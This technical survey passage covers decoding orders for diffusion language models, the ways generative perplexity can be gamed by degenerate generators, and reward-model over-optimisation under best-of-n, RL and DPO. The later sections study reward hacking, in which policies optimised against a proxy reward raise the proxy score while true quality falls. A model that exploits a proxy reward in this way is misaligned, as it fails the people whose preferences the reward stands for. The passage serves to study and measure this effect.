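Simpler greedy rules are common in practice, and there are task results for them. These rules decide only which blank to fill next, not which token to put there. One rule picks the blank whose top token has the highest probability, another the blank with the lowest entropy, and another the blank with the largest margin between its top two tokens. Chen and colleagues compared them with a random order on LLaDA-Instruct-8B, using tasks including GSM8K (school mathematics word problems), MATH500 (harder mathematics), Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target) and Sudoku. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

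| Order of filling | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.8 | 15.0 | 14.4 | 2.2 |
| Highest top probability | 6.8 | 3.4 | 34.0 | 23.8 |
| Lowest entropy | 2.2 | 3.8 | 33.8 | 1.6 |
| Largest margin | 11.1 | 1.8 | 33.9 | 26.6 |
| Eight blocks, left to right | 77.9 | 27.6 | 32.6 | 0.0 |

Filling the blanks the model is most certain about first more than doubled accuracy on Countdown but nearly eliminated it on GSM8K. The token that marks the end of a text is a likely cause of the collapse. LLaDA's instruction-tuning examples vary in length, and its developers fill the unused space with copies of this end token. *Rainbow Padding* (2025) traces early endings to this padding, which inflates the end token's probability in the last positions. The model is then most certain about those positions, so a rule that starts with the most certain blanks fills them with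 end tokens before writing any of the answer.

*VoidPadding* (2026) followed one such run of LLaDA on a canvas of 512 tokens. In the first few steps, LLaDA filled the tail with end tokens, which made more end tokens likely nearer the start. When the experimenters stopped the model from attending to the end tokens already in place, it produced the correct answer, although the early end tokens remained. As with the empty translations that exact search found, the model gives too much probability to stopping, and strict optimisation selects for that error.

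Results with blocks support this explanation. A program that divides the canvas into short blocks and finishes each before starting the next cannot fill the tail early. Ni and colleagues used blocks of 32 tokens and, within each block, filled the least uncertain blank first. LLaDA then solved 78.6% of GSM8K problems, against 43.3% for a fully random order and 78.0% for strict left-to-right order. The same rule had ruined accuracy on the full canvas, but it did as well as any other once it could not place end tokens early. Blocks can also hurt accuracy, and LLaDA solved no Sudoku puzzles with them in Chen and colleagues' test.

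Gentle selection by path entropy helped on these tasks. Chen and colleagues added it to PC-Sampler, a rule they tuned for each task that favours confident predictions near the start of the text. With five particles, sequential Monte Carlo raised accuracy from 79.3% to 81.2% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 40.4% on Countdown. Best-of-5 raised Countdown more, to 42.2%, but added only half a point on GSM8K. A majority vote among five answers added one point on Countdown. These gains are modest for the extra computation, but they show that accuracy improved, which perplexity alone could not establish.

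### What confidence is good for

Surest-first order helps when the hard part of a text comes early. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, asked models to state the answer before the reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B, which writes left to right, had to commit to an answer before working it out, and lost up to 67% of its accuracy relative to the usual order. LLaDA lost at most 14%. On arithmetic problems with a limit of 256 steps, the surest-first rule filled in the answer to a simple sum at about step 10 and to the hardest formula at about step 203. Left-to-right order reached the answer by step 13 at every level of difficulty.

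Delay alone was not enough at the hardest level, where LLaDA got only one answer right. The advantage also weakened when the reasoning was no easier than the answer, because the model's confidence then gave no useful order. Dream, a diffusion model adapted from a left-to-right one, lost about 46% of its accuracy on GSM8K when it had to answer first.

The theoretical argument for confidence-based decoding is that it can be fast. Cai and Li (2026), in *Confidence-Based Decoding is Provably Efficient for Diffusion Language Models*, study a program that fills in blanks at each step until their total entropy passes a threshold. A nearly certain token barely depends on the other blanks, so drawing it alongside them adds little error. They prove that the number of steps needed to get within a KL divergence of $\varepsilon$ of the data distribution grows roughly as $H/\varepsilon$, where $H$ is the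 entropy of the data. For predictable text, this can be far fewer than the number of tokens.

The program in this proof samples each token from the model's distribution and uses entropy only to decide how many blanks to fill at once. It is meant to reproduce the data, including its variety. The result does not support choosing the lowest-entropy text, and it does not address accuracy on tasks.

Any rule of this kind also depends on how reliable the model's confidence is, as the end tokens show. In *Bayesian Entropy-Based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models*, Jiang and Park (2026) try to make that confidence more reliable. They make several slightly different copies of the model by varying some of its parameters, average the copies' predictions, and fill in the blanks where the averaged prediction has the lowest entropy. Blanks on which the copies disagree are filled later.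 The models' confidence then matched their accuracy more closely, and accuracy stayed the same or improved.

### Does free ordering skip the words that matter?

The main criticism of surest-first order is that it limits what a model can solve in many attempts. This is usually measured by Pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Ni and colleagues found that LLaDA solved 40.5% in one attempt with surest-first order and 34.5% with left-to-right order. With 128 attempts, left-to-right order did better, solving 83.0% against 67.1%. With 1,024 attempts, 21.3% of the problems were solved only by left-to-right order, and 0.6% only by surest-first order. Larger blocks, which give the model more freedom over the order, also lowered Pass@k.

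Ni and colleagues' explanation is that a model generating in surest-first order skips words such as "Therefore", "Since" and "Thus". An argument can often go in several directions at these words, so the model is uncertain there and fills in easier tokens further on. By the time it returns, the later text has already settled the direction, and the model only has to choose a word that fits. On MATH-500, they found that the model's entropy at such words was much lower in surest-first order than in left-to-right order, although the average over all tokens was similar.

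Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Diffusion Language Model Decoding through Joint Search*, found a larger gap. With 256 attempts on MATH500, surest-first order solved about 40% of problems, while left-to-right and random order both solved about 80%. By contrast, Ni and colleagues' surest-first runs reached 71.4% on the same benchmark with half as many attempts, and their random order did no better. The direction of the effect is consistent, but its size depends heavily on the settings.

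Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck*, give a proof that confidence limits variety. Suppose a program fills in a blank only when its top token has a probability of at least 95%, and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. The entropy per token then cannot exceed 0.74 nats, which is like choosing among 2.1 equally likely tokens. The same limit applies to the model's perplexity on its own text, which serves as a quality score, so the rule that improves this score also caps variety. But over 256 tokens the cap still allows the equivalent of about $10^{82}$ equally likely texts, so it cannot by itself explain why a model runs out of new solutions after a hundred attempts.

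Jeon and colleagues found a more specific cause in low-confidence remasking, the standard surest-first program. At each step, it draws a random token for every blank, keeps the one with the highest probability, and discards the rest. This amounts to a hidden best-of-$n$, with the model's own probability as the score and the number of blanks as $n$.

Keeping only the most confident draw can remove almost all the randomness from sampling. Jeon and colleagues give an example with 128 blanks and 20 possible tokens, in which the top token has a probability of only 10%, so a single draw gives some other token 90% of the time. But the program keeps another token only if none of the 128 draws produces the top one, which has a probability of $0.9^{128}$, or 0.00014%. Raising the temperature hardly helps. At a temperature of 1.2, only 0.7% of the tokens in LLaDA's answers to GSM8K differed from the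 model's first choice.

The alternative is to choose the surest blank first and then draw one token for it, with no further selection. This raised the share to 37.6%. It also brought Pass@k to about the level of left-to-right order on four benchmarks, with two versions of LLaDA. Since this program still postpones uncertain words, postponement cannot be the main reason for the lost solutions. It may still do some harm, because Ni and colleagues had ranked blanks by entropy or margin on HumanEval, and these variants did better than the standard program but worse than left-to-right order.

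Chen and colleagues ran LLaDA at temperature zero, where the two surest-first programs are identical. The hidden selection therefore cannot have caused the collapse on GSM8K, and the end tokens remain the better explanation.

Jeon and colleagues also tried filling in the most uncertain blank first, at a slightly higher temperature, and then the least uncertain blank at every later step. On HumanEval, 64 attempts with this method solved 69.7% of the problems that a single attempt missed, compared with 54.5% for left-to-right order. Raising the temperature of the first step in left-to-right order gave much smaller gains, so most of the improvement seems to come from choosing one uncertain word before the rest of the text determines it.

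## Does lower perplexity show that the text is better?

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, greedy search cut generative perplexity from 68.5 to as low as 7.9. But perplexity is a proxy for quality, and a generator can lower it without improving the text.

The standard test of a language model is validation perplexity, which measures how much probability the model gives to human-written text. This is impractical for a diffusion language model, because a text's probability is a sum over the vast number of ways the model could generate it. Generative perplexity instead uses a second model, usually GPT-2 Large, to score text generated by the model being tested. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) shows that a low score then means something different.

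### What a low score measures

Let $G$ be the generator's distribution over texts of $L$ tokens, and $R$ the scorer's. The logarithm of generative perplexity is then

$$\ln \mathrm{GenPPL} = \frac{1}{L}\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim G}\left[-\ln R(x)\right]$$

The surprisal $-\ln R(x)$ equals $-\ln G(x)$ plus $\ln \frac{G(x)}{R(x)}$. Averaged over the generator's texts, the first part is the generator's entropy and the second is its KL divergence from the scorer:

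$$\ln \mathrm{GenPPL} = \frac{H(G) + \mathrm{KL}(G \,\|\, R)}{L}$$

Validation perplexity splits in the same way, but its entropy term is the entropy of the human text, which is the same for every model, so a lower score always means a closer fit. The entropy term in generative perplexity is the generator's own, so the score can fall either because the generator has moved closer to the scorer or because it produces a narrower range of texts.

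The best possible score goes to a generator with no variety at all. Let $x^{*}$ be the text to which the scorer gives the highest probability. Then for any generator

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim G}\left[-\ln R(x)\right] \;\geq\; -\ln R(x^{*})$$

because an average cannot be lower than its lowest term, and a generator that always returns $x^{*}$ reaches this minimum.

Suppose the scorer models a coin toss and gives heads a probability of 60%. A generator that imitates the scorer perfectly has an entropy of 0.67 nats per toss and zero divergence from it, which together give a perplexity of 1.96. A generator that always returns heads has zero entropy and a divergence of 0.51 nats per toss, which together give a perplexity of 1.67. The second generator scores better, with a lower perplexity, even though it imitates the scorer less accurately.

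A generator can also lose variety without changing its perplexity. Suppose the scorer's texts cover ten topics that are equally common and equally predictable. Compared with a generator that copies the scorer on all ten topics, one that copies it on only one has an entropy 2.3 nats lower ($\ln 10$) and a divergence 2.3 nats higher. These changes cancel, so both generators have the same perplexity.

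### Nonsense that scores well

Franca and Tong built four generators that need no training and are designed to produce incoherent text. The first repeats a list of the 400 most common tokens, in order of frequency, until it fills 1,024 positions. The second draws 512 tokens at random from the 5,000 most common, then copies them to make the second half. The third strings together common five-token phrases. The fourth draws every token independently from the 64 most common.

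They compared these generators with twelve trained models and with real text from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages often used to train small language models. Self-BLEU in the table measures how much the outputs overlap in short word sequences, and equals 1 when all outputs are identical.

| Source | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy (nats) | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real OpenWebText | 17.1 | 5.48 | 0.050 |
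| Plaid, a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.051 |
| CoBit-M, a trained model | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.545 |
| Fixed list of 400 tokens | 19.6 | 5.93 | 1.000 |
| Random half, then a copy | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.053 |
| Common phrases | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.276 |
| Independent common tokens | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.144 |

The fixed list had a lower perplexity than eleven of the twelve trained models. The list appears about two and a half times in 1,024 tokens, and GPT-2 Large easily predicts a sequence it has already seen. Lists of other lengths also had perplexities far below that of real text, between 4.73 and 7.14. Their unigram entropies, from 5.18 to 5.64, were in the same range as those of the trained models.

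CoBit-M shows that a trained model can have the same problem. Its perplexity and unigram entropy are both close to those of real text, but its outputs overlap with one another about ten times as much as real texts do. When Franca and Tong ran it for more generation steps, its perplexity fell while its outputs became more alike and less like real text. The outputs of another model, ELF-B, also became less like real text as its perplexity fell, but there the individual texts became more repetitive.

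### Why unigram entropy does not catch this

Researchers began reporting unigram entropy alongside perplexity to detect repetitive text. But unigram entropy only measures the variety of tokens within a single text, so a generator that always outputs the same list of 400 different tokens scores well, even though its true entropy is zero.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Open CDLM* that a generator can exactly match the generative perplexity and average unigram entropy of any finite collection of equal-length texts, however varied, while producing at most three of those texts. Each text can be plotted as a point, with its average surprisal on one axis and its unigram entropy on the other. The collection's average always lies inside a triangle formed by three of these points (or, in special cases, on a line between two points or at a single point). Choosing those texts with the right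 probabilities therefore reproduces the average. The entropy of such a generator is at most $\ln 3$, or 1.10 nats for a whole text.

They also built examples from real web pages. A collection of 512 texts had a perplexity of 15.14 and a unigram entropy of 5.443. Replacing it with 512 copies of one well-chosen passage improved both scores, lowering perplexity to 6.43 and raising unigram entropy to 5.735. Another collection mixed 205 texts that repeated themselves with 307 that joined unrelated passages. Its perplexity was 25% lower than that of the real texts, but its unigram entropy was almost the same, at 5.437, because one fault lowered the average and the other raised it.

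Measuring the generator's true entropy would solve the problem, but no practical number of samples is enough to measure it. If 1,024 sampled texts are all different, the simplest entropy estimate is $\ln 1{,}024$, or 6.9 nats, however many other texts the model could have written. By comparison, a perplexity of 17.1 corresponds to a surprisal of about 2,900 nats for a whole text.

Position-wise entropy is a partial remedy. It measures how much the token at each position varies between outputs, so it is zero for the fixed list. Franca and Tong tried dividing perplexity by the exponential of this entropy, which removed the advantage of returning the same text every time. But the generator that copies its first half then scored better than every trained diffusion model, because its tokens vary between outputs while the copying makes the second half of each text easy to predict.

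### What the greedy-search scores mean

Chen and colleagues' scores are comparable with these figures for real text because all three groups used GPT-2 Large to score texts of 1,024 tokens, and Chen and colleagues trained their model on OpenWebText. Their formula for unigram entropy does not state the base of the logarithm, but the entropies are probably in nats. Their plain samples scored 5.45, which is close to real text in nats, while real text would score about 7.9 in bits.

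Perplexity comparisons between generators are less reliable, even when the generators share a name. At 1,024 steps, the masked diffusion model MDLM scored about 42 in tests by Chen and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues, but 110.5 in Franca and Tong's. The difference may come from the numerical precision of the sampling program, which Franca and Tong advise researchers to report.

Five of Chen and colleagues' seven greedy runs had perplexities between 7.9 and 14.0, below both figures for real text. This means the texts were more predictable to GPT-2 Large than human writing, not that they were better written. Their unigram entropies were between 3.84 and 4.59. *Generative Frontiers* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2026) reports an average of 5.43 for real OpenWebText, with one standard deviation on either side covering 5.21 to 5.66. Repetition alone can produce very low perplexities. When Jiang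 and colleagues made real passages start again halfway through, perplexity fell from 15.14 to 4.63.

A perplexity close to that of real text does not show that generated text is good either. Greedy search with four candidates had a perplexity of 19.9, slightly lower than Plaid's 20.7, but its unigram entropy was only 4.83, compared with 5.32 for Plaid.

Chen and colleagues describe their gentler methods as preserving diversity, but they measure diversity by unigram entropy, which shows only that the texts did not become repetitive. Separate outputs may still have become more alike, since that can happen without changing unigram entropy. With best-of-4, a kind of text that makes up 25% of plain samples could make up as much as 68% of the selected ones, because at least one of four samples will be of that kind 68% of the time.

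Perplexity still carries some information about quality. Among the twelve trained models, Franca and Tong found a rank correlation of 0.90 between lower perplexity and higher ratings from Nemotron 3 Ultra, a large language model they used as a judge. When they added the four untrained generators, the correlation fell to 0.46. The gentler methods kept perplexity well above that of real text, so some of the drop in perplexity they achieved probably reflects more fluent writing. However, the correlation was measured across models and may not hold when a search optimises one model's output.

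### Comparing whole curves

A model's perplexity and entropy scores depend partly on its sampling settings. At 64 steps, raising MDLM's temperature from 0.9 to 1.0 increased its unigram entropy from 5.32 to 5.69. Pynadath and colleagues show that changes of this size can reverse the ranking of three models by perplexity.

They propose running each model at many temperatures and plotting perplexity against entropy, which gives a curve called a generative frontier. Researchers can then compare models at the same entropy or the same perplexity. The decomposition justifies this, because if two generators have the same perplexity, the one with the higher entropy must have the lower divergence from the scorer. The best model can depend on where the comparison is made. Of the three models they tested, Duo did best at the entropy of real text and CANDI did best at the perplexity of real text.

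The argument depends on the generator's true entropy, but the plots use unigram entropy instead. Pynadath and colleagues assume that both measures rank generators in the same order. The fixed list breaks this assumption. It has lower perplexity and higher unigram entropy than Plaid, so it would look better on the plot. Frontiers are therefore more reliable for ordinary sampling at different temperatures than for an optimiser that may return much the same text each time.

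Even so, the greedy-search experiment would be more informative if it showed the trade-off between perplexity and repetition. Lowering the temperature also reduces perplexity, with almost no extra compute, but Chen and colleagues' tables include no temperature curve for plain sampling. Without one, it is unclear whether their search methods give less repetitive text than a lower temperature would at the same perplexity.

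Reading some of the text also helps. *Unifusion* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) prints samples beside its frontier. One model had a perplexity of 494 and a unigram entropy of 5.51, close to that of real text, but its sample was a jumble of numbers and names. Another had a perplexity of 60, the lowest of the three models sampled, but produced repetitive fragments of clock times.

### Comparing collections of text

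A distributional distance compares a set of outputs with a set of real texts, so it can detect when the outputs are too similar to each other. MAUVE, a common one, uses a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, groups similar texts into clusters, and compares how the two sets are distributed across the clusters. The score is 1 when the two distributions are identical. In Franca and Tong's tests, the untrained generators scored 0.010 or less, and the trained models scored between 0.307 and 0.925.

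MAUVE is much less sensitive to incoherence than perplexity is. In *Open CDLM*, Jiang and colleagues cut real passages into four blocks and shuffled them, which nearly doubled perplexity but only lowered MAUVE from 0.960 to 0.954. Doubling the spaces between words, which a reader would hardly mind, lowered it to 0.073. The score also depends on the number of texts, and every model in Franca and Tong's tests scored higher with 128 texts than with 1,024. It depends even more on the model that turns texts into numbers. Changing that model moved one generator from second place to ninth, while changing the distance formula made little difference.

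Rare failures can have almost no effect on such a comparison. For the kernel distances that Jiang and colleagues study, if a share $\varepsilon$ of outputs is bad and the rest match real text, the squared distance is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. A generator that fails 1% of the time therefore has one ten-thousandth the squared distance of one that always fails.

Franca and Tong's own measure separates poor quality from missing variety. They fit one compression program to real text and another to generated text, then count the extra bits each needs to encode the other's text. The program fitted to real text needed only 0.050 extra bits per byte to encode text from a model called ELF-M, so that text looked realistic. The program fitted to ELF-M's text needed 0.181 extra bits per byte to encode real text, which suggests that ELF-M leaves out part of what people write. But the programs use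 at most two and a half bytes of context, so the measure reflects spelling and short letter patterns, not whether a text makes sense.

### Asking a judge

Human readers and large language models can judge whether a text makes sense. Three of the four model judges in Franca and Tong's study rated every untrained generator below every trained model, and Nemotron put the fixed list last. The fourth, MiniMax-M3, returned a tie in 93% of comparisons, so its ratings provide little information.

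Nine people also made 300 comparisons between trained models and real text. They rated two models, ELF-M and Plaid, above the real text. This is weak evidence that the two models write better than people, because each source appeared in fewer than 50 comparisons. The readers also saw only the first 35 words, too few to show whether a text later repeats itself or becomes incoherent. Nemotron, which judged full texts, rated real text far above every model.

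Even a perfect judge has the same weakness as perplexity if it scores texts one at a time. A generator's average rating cannot exceed the rating of its best text, so it scores highest by returning that text every time. Franca and Tong therefore recommend reporting judges' ratings together with unigram entropy, position-wise entropy and several distributional distances. They also suggest checking that any new measure ranks the untrained generators last.

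## How far can a learned reward be pushed before quality falls?

Asking a judge about every output is slow and expensive, so developers usually collect a limited number of judgements and train a reward model to predict the rest. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did this for summaries of Reddit posts. They collected about 65,000 comparisons, in each of which a person chose the better of two summaries of the same post. They then took a language model that could already write summaries and added a final layer that outputs a single number, the reward $r(x, y)$ for summary $y$ of post $x$. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of

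$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{better}}) - r(x, y_{\text{worse}})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between two rewards into a probability that a person prefers the first summary. A gap of 1 gives 73%, so the loss is 0.31 if the person prefers that summary and 1.31 if not. A model that gives every summary the same reward has a loss of 0.69, the same as guessing. The loss depends only on the gaps, so the zero point of the reward scale is arbitrary.

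The reward model predicted people's choices fairly well but was biased towards long summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model gave the improved version a higher score less than two-thirds of the time, while other people preferred it about three-quarters of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could push an earlier version of the reward model by training policies against it with KL penalties of different strengths and asking people to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse, and eventually higher rewards went with lower human ratings. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level when they optimised ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary.

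### A gold model in place of people

Plotting such a curve precisely takes many human judgements at every level of optimisation. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They set aside 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

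They then optimised a generator of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score. A gold score of 0 is the average for the generator before optimisation, and one unit is a standard deviation. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator, two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

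The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gains, and $\beta$ describes how quickly they turn into losses. Both differ between the two methods and between proxies. This $\beta$ is not the coefficient that weights a KL penalty.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, then tested it on up to 60,000 draws and found that it still predicted the gold score well. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

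Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so

$$d^{*} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^{*} = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta$, so

$$d^{*} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^{*} = \beta d^{*}$$

Suppose that reinforcement learning against a proxy has $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.3$. The gold score then peaks at 0.82 when $d = e \approx 2.72$, which is a KL divergence of 7.4 nats. If training continues, the score returns to zero at 54.6 nats and then becomes negative, meaning the policy is worse than before training.

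### The divergence of best-of-n

For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues used the usual formula for the KL divergence. To derive it, give each answer a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the generator's answers that score lower. A single draw is equally likely to have any rank. The best of $n$ draws has a rank below $u$ only if all $n$ draws do, which has probability $u^n$, so its density is $nu^{n-1}$. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the resulting integral:

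$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The table combines this formula with the best-of-n law, using made-up coefficients of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$.

| Draws | KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

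The score peaks at $d = 2$, or about 147 draws. With these coefficients, 60,000 draws produce answers barely better than 4 draws. The score returns to zero only at about 24 million draws, because the divergence grows so slowly with the number of draws.

The derivation assumes that no two draws tie. When ties are possible, the formula is only an upper bound. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a generator with two equally likely outputs. Its divergence cannot exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as the number of draws increases. In the earlier sky example, the page of physics terms has a probability of 0.5%, so the divergence cannot exceed $\ln 200$, or 5.3 nats. At 60,000 draws, the formula gives nearly twice that.

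The formula is accurate when the program is unlikely to draw the same answer twice. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the most likely answer. With 100 draws and no answer more likely than one in a million, the error is below 0.02 nats. Long answers easily meet this condition, but a question with a one-word answer may not. The best-of-n law predicts quality from the number of draws in both cases, because the formula gives one value of $d$ for each $n$. When repeats are likely, though, that value may overstate how far the distribution has moved.

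The law also describes an average over many prompts, and single prompts can behave differently. For example, Gao and colleagues used the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" as a prompt. With 10 draws, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, it was an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 draws, it was an answer about a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55.

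### What moves the peak

Larger proxies raised the peak and slowed the decline after it. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every proxy size, while $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew. Small changes in $\beta$ have large effects. In the example above, lowering $\beta$ from 0.30 to 0.25 moves the peak from 7.4 to 16.4 nats and raises the peak score from 0.82 to 1.01.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new data. After one pass over 2,000 comparisons, the test loss was 0.686, close to the 0.693 expected from guessing. Four passes lowered it only to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

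The size of the generator mattered less. Gao and colleagues compared generators of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. Because they tested only two sizes, this is weak evidence that larger generators are no better at exploiting a proxy.

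Later evidence is mixed. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, with language models judging which of two stories was better. Their gold model was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes. In one set of runs, the preferences came from a 4-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its reasoning before each verdict. The gold rating then peaked after about 130 training steps for an 8-billion-parameter policy, about 320 for a 4-billion one, and about 460, near the end of the run, for the two smallest. When the judge gave its verdict directly, larger policies reached higher ratings. The peaks are measured in training steps rather than KL divergence, so they do not directly contradict the earlier result.

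Judge size had a clearer effect. When judges gave direct verdicts, gold ratings for a 4-billion-parameter policy kept improving as the judges grew to 14 billion parameters. Among judges that reasoned before giving a verdict, the 8-billion one did slightly better than the 14-billion one.

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set may not show how much optimisation it can withstand. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with the same test loss withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size and training data. In a counterexample from Raychev and colleagues, one judge agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of test pairs after 250 training steps and on 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were also more accurate at every size than judges that gave direct verdicts, but the direct judges produced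 a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons.

That second result may partly reflect the judges' resemblance to the gold model, which also gave direct verdicts and came from the same model family. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of training, it chose the story from direct-verdict training in only 42.

### What KL divergence can and cannot measure

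In Gao and colleagues' runs, a KL penalty acted like early stopping. It raised the proxy score at a given divergence, but not the gold score. Runs with different penalties all followed the same curve of gold score against divergence, and a stronger penalty made them settle at an earlier point on it.

On this reading, too strong a penalty can keep a policy from reaching the peak. Raychev and colleagues may have seen this when they tried five penalty strengths in fairly short runs and the weakest gave the highest gold rating.

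Gao and colleagues used PPO, an algorithm that also limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent state. This indirectly slows the policy's drift from the original generator. They did not know why this indirect effect seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty.

KL divergence is useful for comparing optimisation pressure within one method, but not between methods. It grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of draws in best-of-n, but roughly with the square of the number of updates in reinforcement learning without a penalty. Training can also change a policy in ways unrelated to the reward, such as favouring one synonym over another, which adds divergence without affecting either score. A small, targeted change can alter behaviour greatly while adding little divergence.

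Reinforcement learning needs much more divergence from the original model than best-of-n does, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. Stiennon and colleagues had found the same with human judges, who rated summaries from the two methods about equally at equal average reward, although the policies trained with reinforcement learning had moved further from the original model.

The proxy score is a better common scale, since both methods optimise it directly. The two methods' curves look much more alike on that scale. Reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, but its gold score reaches a higher peak.

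### The same curve without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. The ideal policy under a KL penalty is the reference distribution multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled, where $\beta$ is the price of divergence. Turning this around expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

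Direct preference optimisation (DPO) substitutes this expression into the loss for comparisons. The constant cancels because both answers have the same prompt, so developers can train the policy directly on the comparisons.

Direct alignment methods such as DPO give the policy no separate score to exploit, but quality still rises and then falls. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarising Reddit posts. They used models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of $\beta$. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

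Quality was highest at a moderate divergence. Most runs with weak constraints did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data and got worse after that. The 1-billion-parameter model began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. *RePO* (2025) found a similar pattern in newer models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, though it varied the amount of training data filtered out rather than the divergence. Quality rose with filtering at first, then fell when too much data was removed.

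The reinforcement learning formula fitted Rafailov and colleagues' results well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well. The results therefore support a rise and fall in quality but don't show which formula is right.

### How much pressure can the data support?

Gao and colleagues found no tidy rule for how their coefficients change with the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the allowed KL divergence, the best achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

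$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}}$$

Aouad and colleagues treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy that stays within a divergence of $K$ then cannot gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ on average, however good its information. The amount of data also limits the gain, because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers and give no information about any others. The best of $m$ normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln m}$ above the mean, so the gain can grow no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They also construct a set of comparisons and a proxy that come within a constant factor of these limits.

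Only some of the answers in the data are relevant to a given prompt. If that share is $p$, the theory suggests a divergence budget of about $\ln(pM)$. With $M$ = 300,000 comparisons and $p$ = 1%, this is 8.0 nats, or best-of-n with about 8,100 draws. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the data unused, while a larger one risks over-optimisation for no further gain. In practice, $p$ is hard to measure, so the rule is more useful for showing how slowly the budget should grow with the data, by only 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase.

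To test the role of data, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws and recorded the highest gold score for each number of comparisons, $M$. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$.

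However, plain $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, and it did slightly better than the proposed law when the labels for this proxy were noisy. The square root fit better for larger proxies with clean labels. The experiments therefore show strongly diminishing returns to data, but the exact formula is less certain. If the gain were proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, 500 times as much data would raise it by only 40%.

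The law describes how high the peak can be, and its curve levels off instead of falling. The proxy in the proof gives each answer the best possible estimate of its true reward, so choosing the highest estimate never lowers the true reward on average. Trained proxies don't have this guarantee, so real curves can start to fall.

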